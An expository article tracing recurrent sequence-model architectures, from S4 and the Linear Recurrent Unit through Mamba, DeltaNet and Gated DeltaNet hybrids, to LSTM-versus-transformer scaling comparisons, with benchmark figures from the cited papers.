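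In 2022, researchers made the diagonal approach work by using complex numbers on the diagonal, which make the numbers in the state oscillate at different frequencies as they fade. Combinations of these fading waves can represent a detailed history, much as combinations of polynomials do. The diagonal of the Legendre matrix contains only real numbers, whose effects fade without oscillating, which is probably why the 2019 attempt failed. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) also replaced the convolution with a parallel scan. Its model averaged 87.4% on the Long Range Arena and reached 98.5% on Path-X, slightly better than S4.

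The diagonal version is simpler than S4 and could have come first. Researchers set the idea aside after one failed trial with poorly chosen numbers, then followed the theory to a harder algorithm before returning to the diagonal version.

### Was the control theory necessary?

In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023), Orvieto, Smith and colleagues tested how much of the theory behind these models was necessary. They started with a plain recurrent network with a hyperbolic tangent activation, placed it in the same surrounding architecture as S4 (six layers with shortcuts, normalisation and nonlinear layers in between), and changed it one step at a time.

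The architecture around S4's recurrent layer accounted for much of its success. With a plain recurrent layer instead, the network got 87.2% on the text task and 88.9% on retrieval, well above the transformers. Removing the hyperbolic tangent, which made the recurrence linear, raised accuracy from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps and from 87.2% to 89.1% on text. The nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones were enough here, although many researchers had believed that a recurrent network needs a nonlinear recurrence to be powerful. Both versions performed at chance on Pathfinder and Path-X.

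The remaining changes produced what the team called the Linear Recurrent Unit:

xₖ = λ ⊙ xₖ₋₁ + γ ⊙ (B uₖ), with γ = √(1 − |λ|²)

The list λ contains one complex factor for each number in the state. The team wrote the size of each factor as exp(−exp(ν)) and trained ν, which keeps the size below 1 and prevents the state from exploding. They also set the initial sizes close to 1. This is essential on Path-X because after 16,384 steps a factor of 0.999 leaves less than one ten-millionth of a signal, while 0.9999 leaves 19%. But a state that fades slowly accumulates its inputs. With a factor of 0.999 and random inputs, it grows to about 22 times the size of a typical input, so γ scales the inputs down. With these changes the network matched S4 and its successors on all six tasks.

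The Linear Recurrent Unit uses neither polynomials nor continuous time. S4 had already departed from the theory, because it used the HiPPO matrix without the division by k that the guarantee of remembering the whole past relied on. Both models use a linear recurrence that starts with factors of suitable size. In one of the S4 experiments, models with different starting matrices all reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 points.

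The theory was still useful as a guide. Random matrices fail, but HiPPO gave researchers one that worked, and they could then find out which of its properties mattered. Orvieto and colleagues, including Albert Gu, who had led the work on S4, knew from S4 that a recurrent layer could solve Path-X. They also point out that their scaling by γ resembles an effect of S4's conversion from continuous time. Continuous time also makes it possible to adapt a model to a different sampling rate without retraining. On recordings of ten spoken words, S4 recognised 98.3% at the sampling rate used in training, and 96.3% when the rate was halved and the step size doubled.

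The 61 years between Kalman and S4 are mostly a poor measure of missed opportunity, because control engineers wanted to describe machines, and a reader of their papers would have had to invent the trainable layer, suitable starting values and much else. The Linear Recurrent Unit is a better basis for an estimate. Everything it needed, including GPUs, ResNet's shortcuts and normalisation, was available by about 2017, when Eric Martin and Chris Cundy trained linear recurrent networks with a parallel scan. A better-informed search might therefore have produced a network like S4 perhaps four years earlier. The belief that recurrence had to be nonlinear probably explains part of that delay.

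### Mamba makes the parameters depend on the input

S4 treats every token alike. Its filter weights an input according to how long ago it came, so it cannot keep a name from the start of a story and ignore the filler words after it. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, identifies weakness on dense material such as text as the main shortcoming of earlier state-space models, and responds by calculating Δ, B and C from the current token:

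xₖ = exp(Δₖ A) xₖ₋₁ + Δₖ Bₖ uₖ

Suppose A is −1. If a filler word produces a Δ of 0.001, the state keeps 99.9% of its content and takes in almost nothing. After 500 such words, it still holds 61% of its original content. If a full stop produces a Δ of 3, the state loses 95% of its content in one step, which makes room for the next sentence.

Mamba's step size brings back the gating of the LSTM, but it depends only on the current input, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous output. Mamba's recurrence therefore remains linear in the state, so a parallel scan can still compute it, although the changing factors rule out convolution. The computation needed to process a sequence grows in proportion to its length, and Gu and Dao report improvements on real data up to a million steps.

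By this point the link to control theory had loosened. The Mamba paper gives the textbook conversion from continuous to discrete time, but the released code used a simpler approximation that matched no established method. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a justification for it more than two years later.

### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

Each new version of the design simplified the state matrix further. S4 used complex numbers and a correction, Mamba a diagonal of real numbers, and Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published in 2024, a single number αₖ by which the whole state of a unit shrinks. The purpose was speed. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying large matrices, and with a single factor most of the calculation takes that form:

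Y = (L ⊙ CBᵀ) U

The rows of U are the inputs. Multiplying C by B compares every position with every other, much as attention compares queries with keys, and L reduces each match by all the factors α between the two positions. Mamba-2 cuts the sequence into chunks, uses this formula inside each chunk, and passes a state from one chunk to the next, so the amount of computation does not grow with the square of the whole length. The formula also shows that Mamba-2 is closely related to linear attention. The drawback of the simplification is that, according to Lahoti and colleagues, who include both inventors of Mamba-2, it performs worse than the first Mamba when both generate text at the same speed.

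Another loss is the ability to keep track of simple information, such as whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A model doing this must switch its answer each time it reads a one. A state that only shrinks by positive factors cannot switch back and forth, but a state that rotates can, by turning 180 degrees for each one it reads. A single-layer LSTM can solve this task, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

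The latest version, Mamba-3 (March 2026), restores the rotation by making the state complex-valued again. It scores 100 on the odd-or-even task. On arithmetic without brackets, it scores 98.5, compared with 47.8 for Mamba-2. A second change lets each update use the previous input as well as the current one.

The third change makes use of idle hardware. When Mamba generates text, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. It performs about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, although the GPU in question could perform about 295. One variant of Mamba-3 therefore combines four inputs and outputs per unit in each update instead of one. This requires up to four times as much calculation as Mamba-2 but takes hardly any extra time.

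Such a model's speed advantage over a transformer depends on the task. In the team's test, a Mamba-3 model and a Llama transformer, each with about a billion weights, took nearly the same time to process a 512-token prompt and generate 512 more tokens. When the prompt and output were each 16,384 tokens long, the transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3. But the transformer processed the 16,384-token prompt a quarter faster, so Mamba-3 would offer no speed advantage to a user who wants a one-line answer about a long document.

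### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

A state of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds at most 16,000 bits. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits, so the state can store at most about 480 of them exactly, however well the model is trained. A transformer keeps keys and values for every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the length of the input. A model with a fixed-size state does well when it can predict which details will matter, but badly when it may be asked about any of them.

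Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens and measured both kinds of performance. The first column in the table shows the average score on seven tests of general knowledge and common sense. In the other two tests, the model must extract a stated fact from a web page or from an official document of up to about 2,000 tokens.

| Model | General tests, % | Web pages, % | Documents, % |
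|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Mamba-3, basic | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, four inputs | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |
| Mamba-2 with some attention | – | 58.2 | 71.0 |
| Mamba-3 with some attention | – | 58.5 | 65.9 |

The recurrent models match or slightly beat the transformer on the general tests. They are far behind in extraction, where even the better version of Mamba-3 closes less than a third of the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer. The transformer did worse on one test, which hid a single fact in a text twice as long as any in training. It never found the fact, while the basic Mamba-3 found it 88% of the time. The team suspects the failure was caused by how this transformer encodes positions, since position codes often stop working on texts longer than those in training.

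Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, argue that the recall gap comes mainly from difficulties in training. Their models read a list of pairs such as A 6, I 9, C 7 and then had to give the numbers paired with several of the letters. Earlier experiments had suggested that a recurrent model can do this only if its state is roughly as large as the list is long. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated those experiments with many more learning rates, in more than 3,000 training runs. The transformers succeeded over a wide range of rates, but Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range and scored near zero outside it. The earlier experiments had tried rates on either side of that narrow range. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved lists much longer than the supposed limit. One layer of Mamba was enough for the task, whereas a transformer needed two.

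This is the same kind of error that made the LSTM look worse than its rivals until Melis and colleagues retuned it, and it is a good reason to distrust comparisons that use one setting for every design. Okpekpe and Orvieto acknowledge that real differences in expressive power exist, and in their own experiments small recurrent models still trailed transformers after tuning. Their lists contained at most a few hundred items, far fewer than the facts in a long report. For short texts, better training might well close much of the gap in the table, whose models all followed one training procedure. But no learning rate lets a model store more unpredictable detail than the bits in its state can hold.

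### Hybrids with attention

Developers have responded by putting a few attention layers back. In the hybrid models in the table, every sixth layer uses attention. The recurrent layers carry a running summary, and the attention layers look up exact details. Because only one layer in six stores keys and values, these take up a sixth as much memory as in a transformer with the same number of layers, though that memory still grows with the text. Lahoti and colleagues expect most recurrent layers of this kind to end up in hybrids.

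IBM's Granite 4.0, a family of open-weight models released in October 2025, consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer. Kate Soule, who directs product management for the models, says that memory use falls by as much as 70%, so tasks that used to need several high-end GPUs can run on one. IBM trained the models on sequences of more than half a million tokens and tested their performance on up to 128,000. The largest model is also a mixture of experts and uses nine billion of its 32 billion weights for each token.

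Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 replace most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers. Nvidia reports that they run up to three times faster than open transformers of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with equal or better accuracy. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, first released in December 2025, add mixtures of experts. Other developers combine attention with layers based on the delta rule instead of Mamba.

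The design saves memory and time, although the amount depends on the length of the text, and the developers chose the tasks on which they measured it. Gains in quality are harder to attribute to the architecture. IBM reports that a Granite hybrid with three billion weights outperforms its earlier transformer with eight billion, but the newer model also had newer training data and methods. Comparisons between Nemotron-H and other companies' models have the same problem.

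Nvidia researchers ran a better test in 2024, training a transformer and a hybrid with eight billion weights each on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Only 7% of the hybrid's layers used attention, but it scored higher than the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. A model with Mamba-2 layers and no attention fell behind on tasks that required copying from the text. Mixing the two kinds of layer therefore appears to improve quality modestly, and the main argument for hybrids is their lower cost.

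Nobody yet has a reliable way to design these hybrids. When Lahoti and colleagues added one normalising step to the recurrent layers of their Mamba-3 hybrid, the model's success rate at finding a hidden fact in texts of twice the training length rose from 36% to 100%. But the same step lowered its score on official documents from 65.9% to 52.4%.

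## Fast weights and the delta rule, from 1960 and 1991 to current language models

Current hybrid models also use a second kind of recurrent layer, which the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI have chosen over Mamba. The layer's state is a matrix that works as a small, temporary network. Schmidhuber described such a network in 1991, and the newest versions update it with the delta rule, which dates from 1960.

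### A network that writes another network's weights

An ordinary network's weights stay fixed after training. In Schmidhuber's design, a "slow" network with ordinary weights reads the input and changes the weights of a second, "fast" network at every step, so the fast weights serve as a short-term memory. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) presented this as an alternative to recurrent networks that might need less storage, because a single weight could hold information that would otherwise need a whole unit. A layer of 100 units holds 100 numbers, but the connections between two such layers can hold 10,000.

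The experiments were tiny, and in one the network had to link two signals across a gap of unknown length. An informal reproduction, cybertronai's *fast-weights-unknown-delay*, uses six numbers per step, four for a bit pattern, one for a signal to store it and one for a signal to recall it. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) applied fast weights to another task, attaching content to a variable name for as long as the network needs it.

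Other researchers had proposed quickly changing weights in the 1980s. According to Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent how to change them. In the version that matters today, the slow network turns each input xₜ into two lists of numbers, now called a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and adds the resulting matrix to the fast weights:

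Wₜ = σ(Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ)

yₜ = Wₜxₜ

Here σ is a squashing function, which the following example leaves out. If the values are single numbers and the keys are pairs, the memory W has two weights. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) makes them (3, 0), and storing 7 under (0, 1) makes them (3, 7). To read the memory, the network multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the products, so (1, 0) returns 3 and (0, 1) returns 7.

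### Attention without the softmax

Attention turns matches into weights with a function called the softmax, which takes the exponential of each match and divides by the sum. For a query q, the output at position t is

oₜ = Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ)

with sums over all positions up to t. Without the exponential and the division, this becomes

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ

The last step only moves the brackets, but the sum inside them no longer contains the query. A program can therefore keep the sum as a running total, Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and discard the individual keys and values. Comparing a query with 10,000 keys of 100 numbers each takes a million multiplications, while multiplying it by a 100 × 100 matrix takes 10,000, however long the text is.

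*Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of this linear attention that keeps the division. It replaces the exponential of the match with a product φ(k)·φ(q), where φ adds 1 to positive numbers and takes the exponential of negative ones, so that all matches stay positive. The exact softmax cannot be split into such a product unless φ produces infinitely long lists. The layer runs as a recurrent network when generating output, but a GPU can process all positions in parallel during training. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported speedups of up to 4,000 times on very long sequences, with results close to the transformer's in image generation and speech recognition.

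Schlag and colleagues then pointed out that the running total is the 1991 update with σ removed, and called the two formally equivalent apart from normalisation. The 1991 network applied σ, a squashing function, to the whole matrix at every step, which made the recurrence nonlinear and ruled out the shortcuts that allow parallel training. It also had no separate query, because it read its memory with the input itself.

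The equivalence holds for linear attention but not for the 2017 transformer, which uses a softmax and stores every key and value separately. The softmax lets a transformer concentrate on the best match. If two values have match scores of 5 and 3, linear attention weights them 5 to 3, while the softmax weights them about 7 to 1. Linear attention also has limited storage because it keeps all its pairs in one matrix, and if each key has 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can avoid overlapping. When Schlag and colleagues tested recall with such keys, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 stored pairs, but softmax attention had trouble only above 500. The proof therefore gives limited support to Schmidhuber's claim to have anticipated the transformer.

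### Correcting the memory instead of adding to it

Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, and a model stores both values under the same key. If the model adds the new value to the old one, its memory holds 8, which is neither value.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a suitable repair at Stanford in 1960, as a way to train simple adaptive circuits. Their delta rule changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the desired output and the actual one. Signal engineers have used it ever since, under the name of least mean squares. Schlag and colleagues applied it to fast weights in 2021. Their network first reads what the memory holds under the new key and then writes only the difference:

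Plain addition: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Delta rule: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The model calculates the writing strength βₜ, between 0 and 1, from the current token. In the example, the memory returns 3, so the difference is 5 − 3 = 2. With β = 1, the memory then holds 3 + 2 = 5, and with β = 0.5 it would hold 3 + 1 = 4.

The delta rule limits the damage from overlapping keys but does not prevent it. If the memory from the earlier example, (3, 7), has to store 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), plain addition changes it to (9, 15). The new key then returns 17.4, and the older keys return 9 and 15 instead of 3 and 7. The delta rule changes the memory to (4.56, 9.08), so the new key returns exactly 10 and the older keys return 4.56 and 9.08.

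Each correction is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the memory's output, with β as the step size. The fast weights are therefore trained a little at every token, even when the model is in use and its slow weights are fixed.

Schlag and colleagues tested this network, later named DeltaNet, on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives perplexities.

| Model | 40 million weights | 90 million weights |
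|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear attention, plain addition | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap to the transformer in the smaller model and nearly half of it in the larger one. The rule mattered far more when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next. In that setting, plain addition failed, with a perplexity above 260, while DeltaNet reached 29.4. A transformer variant built for long texts scored 30.1 with eight times as much memory as DeltaNet, and 25.5 with 48 times as much.

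### Making the delta rule parallel

When updates to the memory are simply added, a GPU can compute all of them before summing them. The delta rule makes this harder because each correction depends on what the memory returns, and therefore on all earlier corrections. The 2021 program therefore processed the text one token at a time, which left most of the GPU idle. DeltaNet's recurrence is linear, so a parallel scan would work in principle, but it would have to store and multiply a full matrix for every token.

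Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way around this. They wrote the memory as a plain sum of corrected values uᵢ, each attached to its key:

uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ uᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ))

where the sum runs over the tokens before t. In the example with 3 and 5, u₁ is 3 and u₂ is 5 − 3 × 1 = 2, which again add up to 5. The formula needs only the overlaps between keys, never the whole memory. As with Mamba-2, the program handles the text in chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, and it finds all the corrected values in a chunk with a few matrix operations. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes 64 consecutive steps instead of 4,096. The compact way of writing a product of many updates, on which the method relies, came from a numerical analysis paper of 1985.

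The team could now train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. It had almost the same perplexity as a transformer (16.87 against 16.85) and averaged 51.6% on general tests, compared with 50.9% for the transformer and 50.0% for Mamba. At extracting facts from web pages it scored 49.5%, better than Mamba's 41.4% but well below the transformer's 66.6%, as expected for a model with a fixed-size state. Replacing two of its layers with full attention raised its score to 71.0%. A version with three billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 59.8% on a different set of tests, against 62.3% for a transformer trained with the same settings.

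Besides speeding up the 2021 design, Yang and colleagues changed how the network scales its keys and queries. In models with 340 million weights, this change alone lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0, a larger effect than the difference between DeltaNet and Mamba. The original version would probably have looked like a failure even if someone had spent the time and money to scale it up.

### What Gated DeltaNet added

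DeltaNet corrects one association at a time, so it cannot quickly clear its memory when the subject changes. Mamba-2 has the opposite weakness, since it can shrink everything in its state but cannot remove one item. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two:

Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. With α = 1, this is the delta rule with its terms rearranged, and with α near 0, almost all of the old memory disappears. Suppose a memory holds 3 under one key and 7 under another that does not overlap with it. Writing 5 under the first key with α = 0.5 and β = 1 replaces the 3 with 5 and halves the 7 to 3.5. The factor α is in effect the LSTM's forget gate, except that it depends only on the current token, as in Mamba.

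One test shows what each part contributes by having models with 1.3 billion parameters find a fact hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The surrounding text was either a repeated phrase, which a model can ignore, or real essays, which fill up its memory.

| Model | Item in repeated filler, % | Number in essays, % | Long code in essays, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
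| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet retains a fact almost perfectly when it has nothing else to store, but Mamba-2 loses the fact even then. In essays, Mamba-2 finds a number far more often than DeltaNet, but finds a long code far less often. Gated DeltaNet does well with repeated filler and with numbers in essays, although its score for numbers drops to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens.

On ordinary benchmarks the advantage is much smaller. Gated DeltaNet averaged 55.3% on general tests, and Mamba-2 averaged 54.9%. On tests of recall from real documents, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6% and Mamba-2 29.8%. The transformer got 37.0% on recall, and a hybrid that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens got 39.0%.

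These comparisons probably make the new design look somewhat better than it is. All models used the same peak learning rate, and the transformer had a perplexity of 18.5, worse than plain DeltaNet's 17.7. In the earlier study, which used different training text, the two had tied. The transformer might have done better if it had been tuned as carefully as the other models.

### The Qwen and Kimi hybrids

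Alibaba was the first large developer to adopt Gated DeltaNet. Its Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has 80 billion weights but uses only about three billion per token because its experts are sparse. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses full attention. Alibaba reported that the base model slightly outperformed its dense 32-billion-weight model and cost less than a tenth as much to train. Most of that saving must come from the sparse experts, since the dense model does about ten times as much calculation per token. Alibaba kept the three-to-one ratio in Qwen3.5. The first and largest open-weight Qwen3.5 model, released in February 2026, has 397 billion weights.

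A month after Qwen3-Next, Moonshot AI published a more informative comparison. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid with 48 billion weights, three billion of them active, and compared it with a full-attention model trained by the same recipe. Their layer, Kimi Delta Attention, refines Gated DeltaNet's forgetting mechanism. Both designs keep several matrices in each layer, one for each "head". Gated DeltaNet shrinks a head's whole matrix by one factor, whereas Kimi Delta Attention gives each feature its own factor, so a head can keep some features longer while it clears others. This model also has three such layers for each full-attention layer.

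On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, *Kimi Linear* reports 47.2 for full attention, 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and 51.0 for one with the new layer. Most of the improvement on this exam therefore came from the finer forgetting. On a test with 128,000 tokens of text, Kimi Linear scored 84.3 and ran almost four times as fast as full attention, according to Moonshot AI's project page. With a million tokens, it generated text up to six times faster. Memory for keys and values fell by up to 75%, as the ratio implies. Zhang and colleagues say this is the first time a linear-attention hybrid has beaten full attention in a fair comparison. However, Moonshot was testing its own design, and the shared training recipe may suit that design better than full attention.

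Moonshot AI then used the design in Kimi K3, a model nearly 60 times the size. The company lists 69 of K3's 93 layers as Kimi Delta Attention and 24 as full attention. According to SemiAnalysis's summary of the configuration file, every fourth layer and the last one use full attention, and each recurrent layer has 96 heads of dimension 128. Each head keeps a 128 × 128 matrix, so the layer's state contains about 1.6 million numbers. A full-attention layer stores a compressed list of roughly 500 numbers per token, so it exceeds that total after about 3,000 tokens and stores some 300 times as much at a million tokens.

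Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 also has no positional encodings. Transformers usually need them because attention by itself ignores token order, but a recurrent layer reads the tokens in sequence. Schlag and colleagues found in 2021 that DeltaNet did slightly better without positional encodings.

Moonshot has not published how much the delta rule alone contributes to K3. The company says K3's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot attributes this gain to the new attention layers, new connections across depth, sparser experts and better data combined. The next version, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, kept all 69 recurrent layers. According to Raschka, it changed the other 24 to sparse attention, in which each query draws on at most 2,048 selected positions.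 GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, also uses Kimi Delta Attention.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Shanghai company MiniMax adopted linear attention earlier than Alibaba or Moonshot, in models from January and June 2025 with 456 billion weights. But its M2 model of October 2025 uses full attention in every layer. M2 has 229.9 billion weights, 9.8 billion of them active, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

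Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the choice of full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) posted on October 30, the day Kimi Linear appeared. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time, including exams, mathematics and long texts. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model must combine several separate facts. The team devised a test for this weakness that needed less computation and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether the test would still predict performance in bigger models. Running enough experiments to find out would have taken a great deal of computation, which linear attention is supposed to save.

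Sun also lists practical obstacles. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors, which had caused serious trouble in training an earlier model. Memory traffic slows many linear layers during training as well as when they generate text. Two standard ways to serve models cheaply are also harder to use. The first reuses the stored beginning of a conversation, which is easy when each token's keys and values are stored separately but not when they are all combined in a single matrix. In the second, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. If the large model rejects some, a recurrent layer has to restore an earlier state. Sun considers these problems solvable and writes that the company is still working on efficient attention.

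Many readers took the post as a rejection of the whole approach. Scholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not claimed this. The rejected design also differed from the others. It used Lightning Attention, which Yang and colleagues classify as linear attention with a fixed rate of forgetting, so it had neither the delta rule nor a forget gate that responds to the text. Only one layer in eight used full attention, half the share in the Qwen and Kimi models.

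Kimi Linear does not fully answer MiniMax's objection, because the deficits appeared at a larger scale than Moonshot's controlled comparison. K3 shows that a very large hybrid can be a strong model, but not whether full attention would have made it stronger. MiniMax's post gives no measurements of the deficits, so outsiders cannot judge how much the delta rule or more attention layers would have helped. MiniMax has turned to sparse attention for its next model, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Sparse attention also saves computation, but it can leave the stored tokens intact.

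MiniMax discovered a weakness only after training a large model, because its small experiments had not revealed it. Small experiments had also failed to reveal the ReLU's advantage.

### What the 1991 network was waiting for

Fast-weight layers first clearly outperformed a strong transformer in the hybrids of 2024, 33 years after Schmidhuber's report. For most of that time, there was no computationally demanding alternative for them to replace. Sun estimates that linear attention in theory takes less computation than full attention only beyond a few thousand tokens, and GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, could process at most 2,048. The advantage became useful only when developers wanted models to process whole books and code collections.

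Most of the missing components, including the delta rule, the forget gate and the matrix method of 1985, were in print by 2000. A 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others, cited by Schlag and colleagues, had also noted the link to attention before the transformer existed. Katharopoulos and colleagues nevertheless arrived at linear attention by simplifying the transformer.

The clearest avoidable delay was the three years after 2021. DeltaNet had promising results and the hardware was available, but the method lacked an algorithm that a specialist in numerical linear algebra might have recognised quickly. A better-informed search could perhaps have saved most of that time.

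## LSTM against the transformer, 2017 to 2026

When Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, LSTM was the standard design for language. Within a few years it had almost disappeared from large language models. LSTM was slow to train because each step depended on the one before. It also improved less than the transformer with additional compute, a weakness that is easy to underestimate in small experiments. Since 2024 several groups, including one with LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, have tried to fix one or both problems.

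### Waiting for the previous step

Each LSTM gate reads the cell's previous output, so even a GPU has to work through a sequence one step at a time.

In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) compared the LSTM's training time on a GPU with that of a simplified version whose steps can run in parallel. With batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, one training step took about 3 milliseconds for the simplified version and about 0.7 seconds for the LSTM, 235 times as long. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, the times were 3.4 milliseconds and about 4.6 seconds. The gap was smaller in practice, because the team wrote both networks in plain PyTorch code, and PyTorch's built-in LSTM is far better optimised. But the LSTM's training time grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text in any implementation.

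Badger (2026), in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation*, attributes the LSTM's displacement partly to two advantages of the transformer besides speed. The transformer had a lower loss than an LSTM with the same number of weights, and it made better use of a longer context. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured both advantages in 2020.

### A gap that grows with compute

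Researchers count operations to compare two methods independently of their speed on a particular chip. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C). A gain of 8 means that the new method needs one eighth as many operations. The gain can change with C, although many estimates treat it as a single number. When it grows with C, the new method has a scale-dependent advantage.

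Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the transformer's gain over the LSTM is of this kind. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. The LSTM followed the settings that Melis and colleagues had found in 2017, but without dropout, which made it worse on a dataset too large to memorise. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of compute:

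Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. No model can get its loss below the constant 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponents determine how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. To halve the rest, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute, and an LSTM about 31,000 times as much.

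| Point of comparison | Perplexity | LSTM's compute as a multiple of the transformer's |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the floor | about 200 | 7.9 |
| Loss 2.5 above the floor | about 80 | 29 |
| Compute of 2017 models (estimate) | – | about 77 |

The factor of 29 is close to earlier estimates that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Anson Ho and colleagues put the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers at 60, and Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20 to 50 for runs of about 10¹⁹ operations. The factor of 29 probably also involves some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM gets to within 2.5 of the floor after roughly 10¹⁸ operations, but the largest LSTM, with 40 training tokens per weight, can hardly have used more than about 10¹⁷.

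### What a small experiment would have shown

Suppose someone in 2017 had found a change to the LSTM that cut the compute it needed by a factor of eight at every scale. At the easier threshold, the improved LSTM would have needed the same compute as the transformer. At the harder threshold it would have needed nearly four times as much, and at the scale of 2017 models nearly ten times. A laboratory that tested only at the easier threshold could have chosen the wrong design for its largest model, even if it had tuned both networks perfectly.

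At a small enough scale, the LSTM might even have the lower loss. The two fitted curves cross at around 10¹³ operations. A 1990s workstation, at ten million operations per second, would have taken about 12 days to do that many. The crossing point is only a rough guide, because the team fitted the curves to runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations, and a model trained with a thousandth of that learns little beyond which words are common. Still, a researcher who had tried a transformer in 1997 might well have seen no advantage and abandoned it.

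Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested did not behave like this. They built a "retro" transformer with the position codes, normalisation, unit functions and learning-rate schedule of the early years. Its exponent was −0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, and it needed only 1.33 times as much compute to match the modern version. Changing one component at a time had suggested a combined 3.55-fold gain. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in the Model T. Multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer predicted a 21.7-fold gain at the easier threshold, almost three times the measured 7.9.

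### The 3,360-fold gain

Ho and colleagues had estimated from the results of published models that language models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than those of 2012 to reach the same performance. Small-scale experiments could not account for a reduction nearly this large. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to the compute of 2023 models, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

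The change from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Kaplan's 2020 paper had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but DeepMind found in 2022, with its Chinchilla model, that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Everything else the team counted, including mixtures of experts, adds a factor of 2.6. The change of architecture contributed 72% of the total, measured in doublings.

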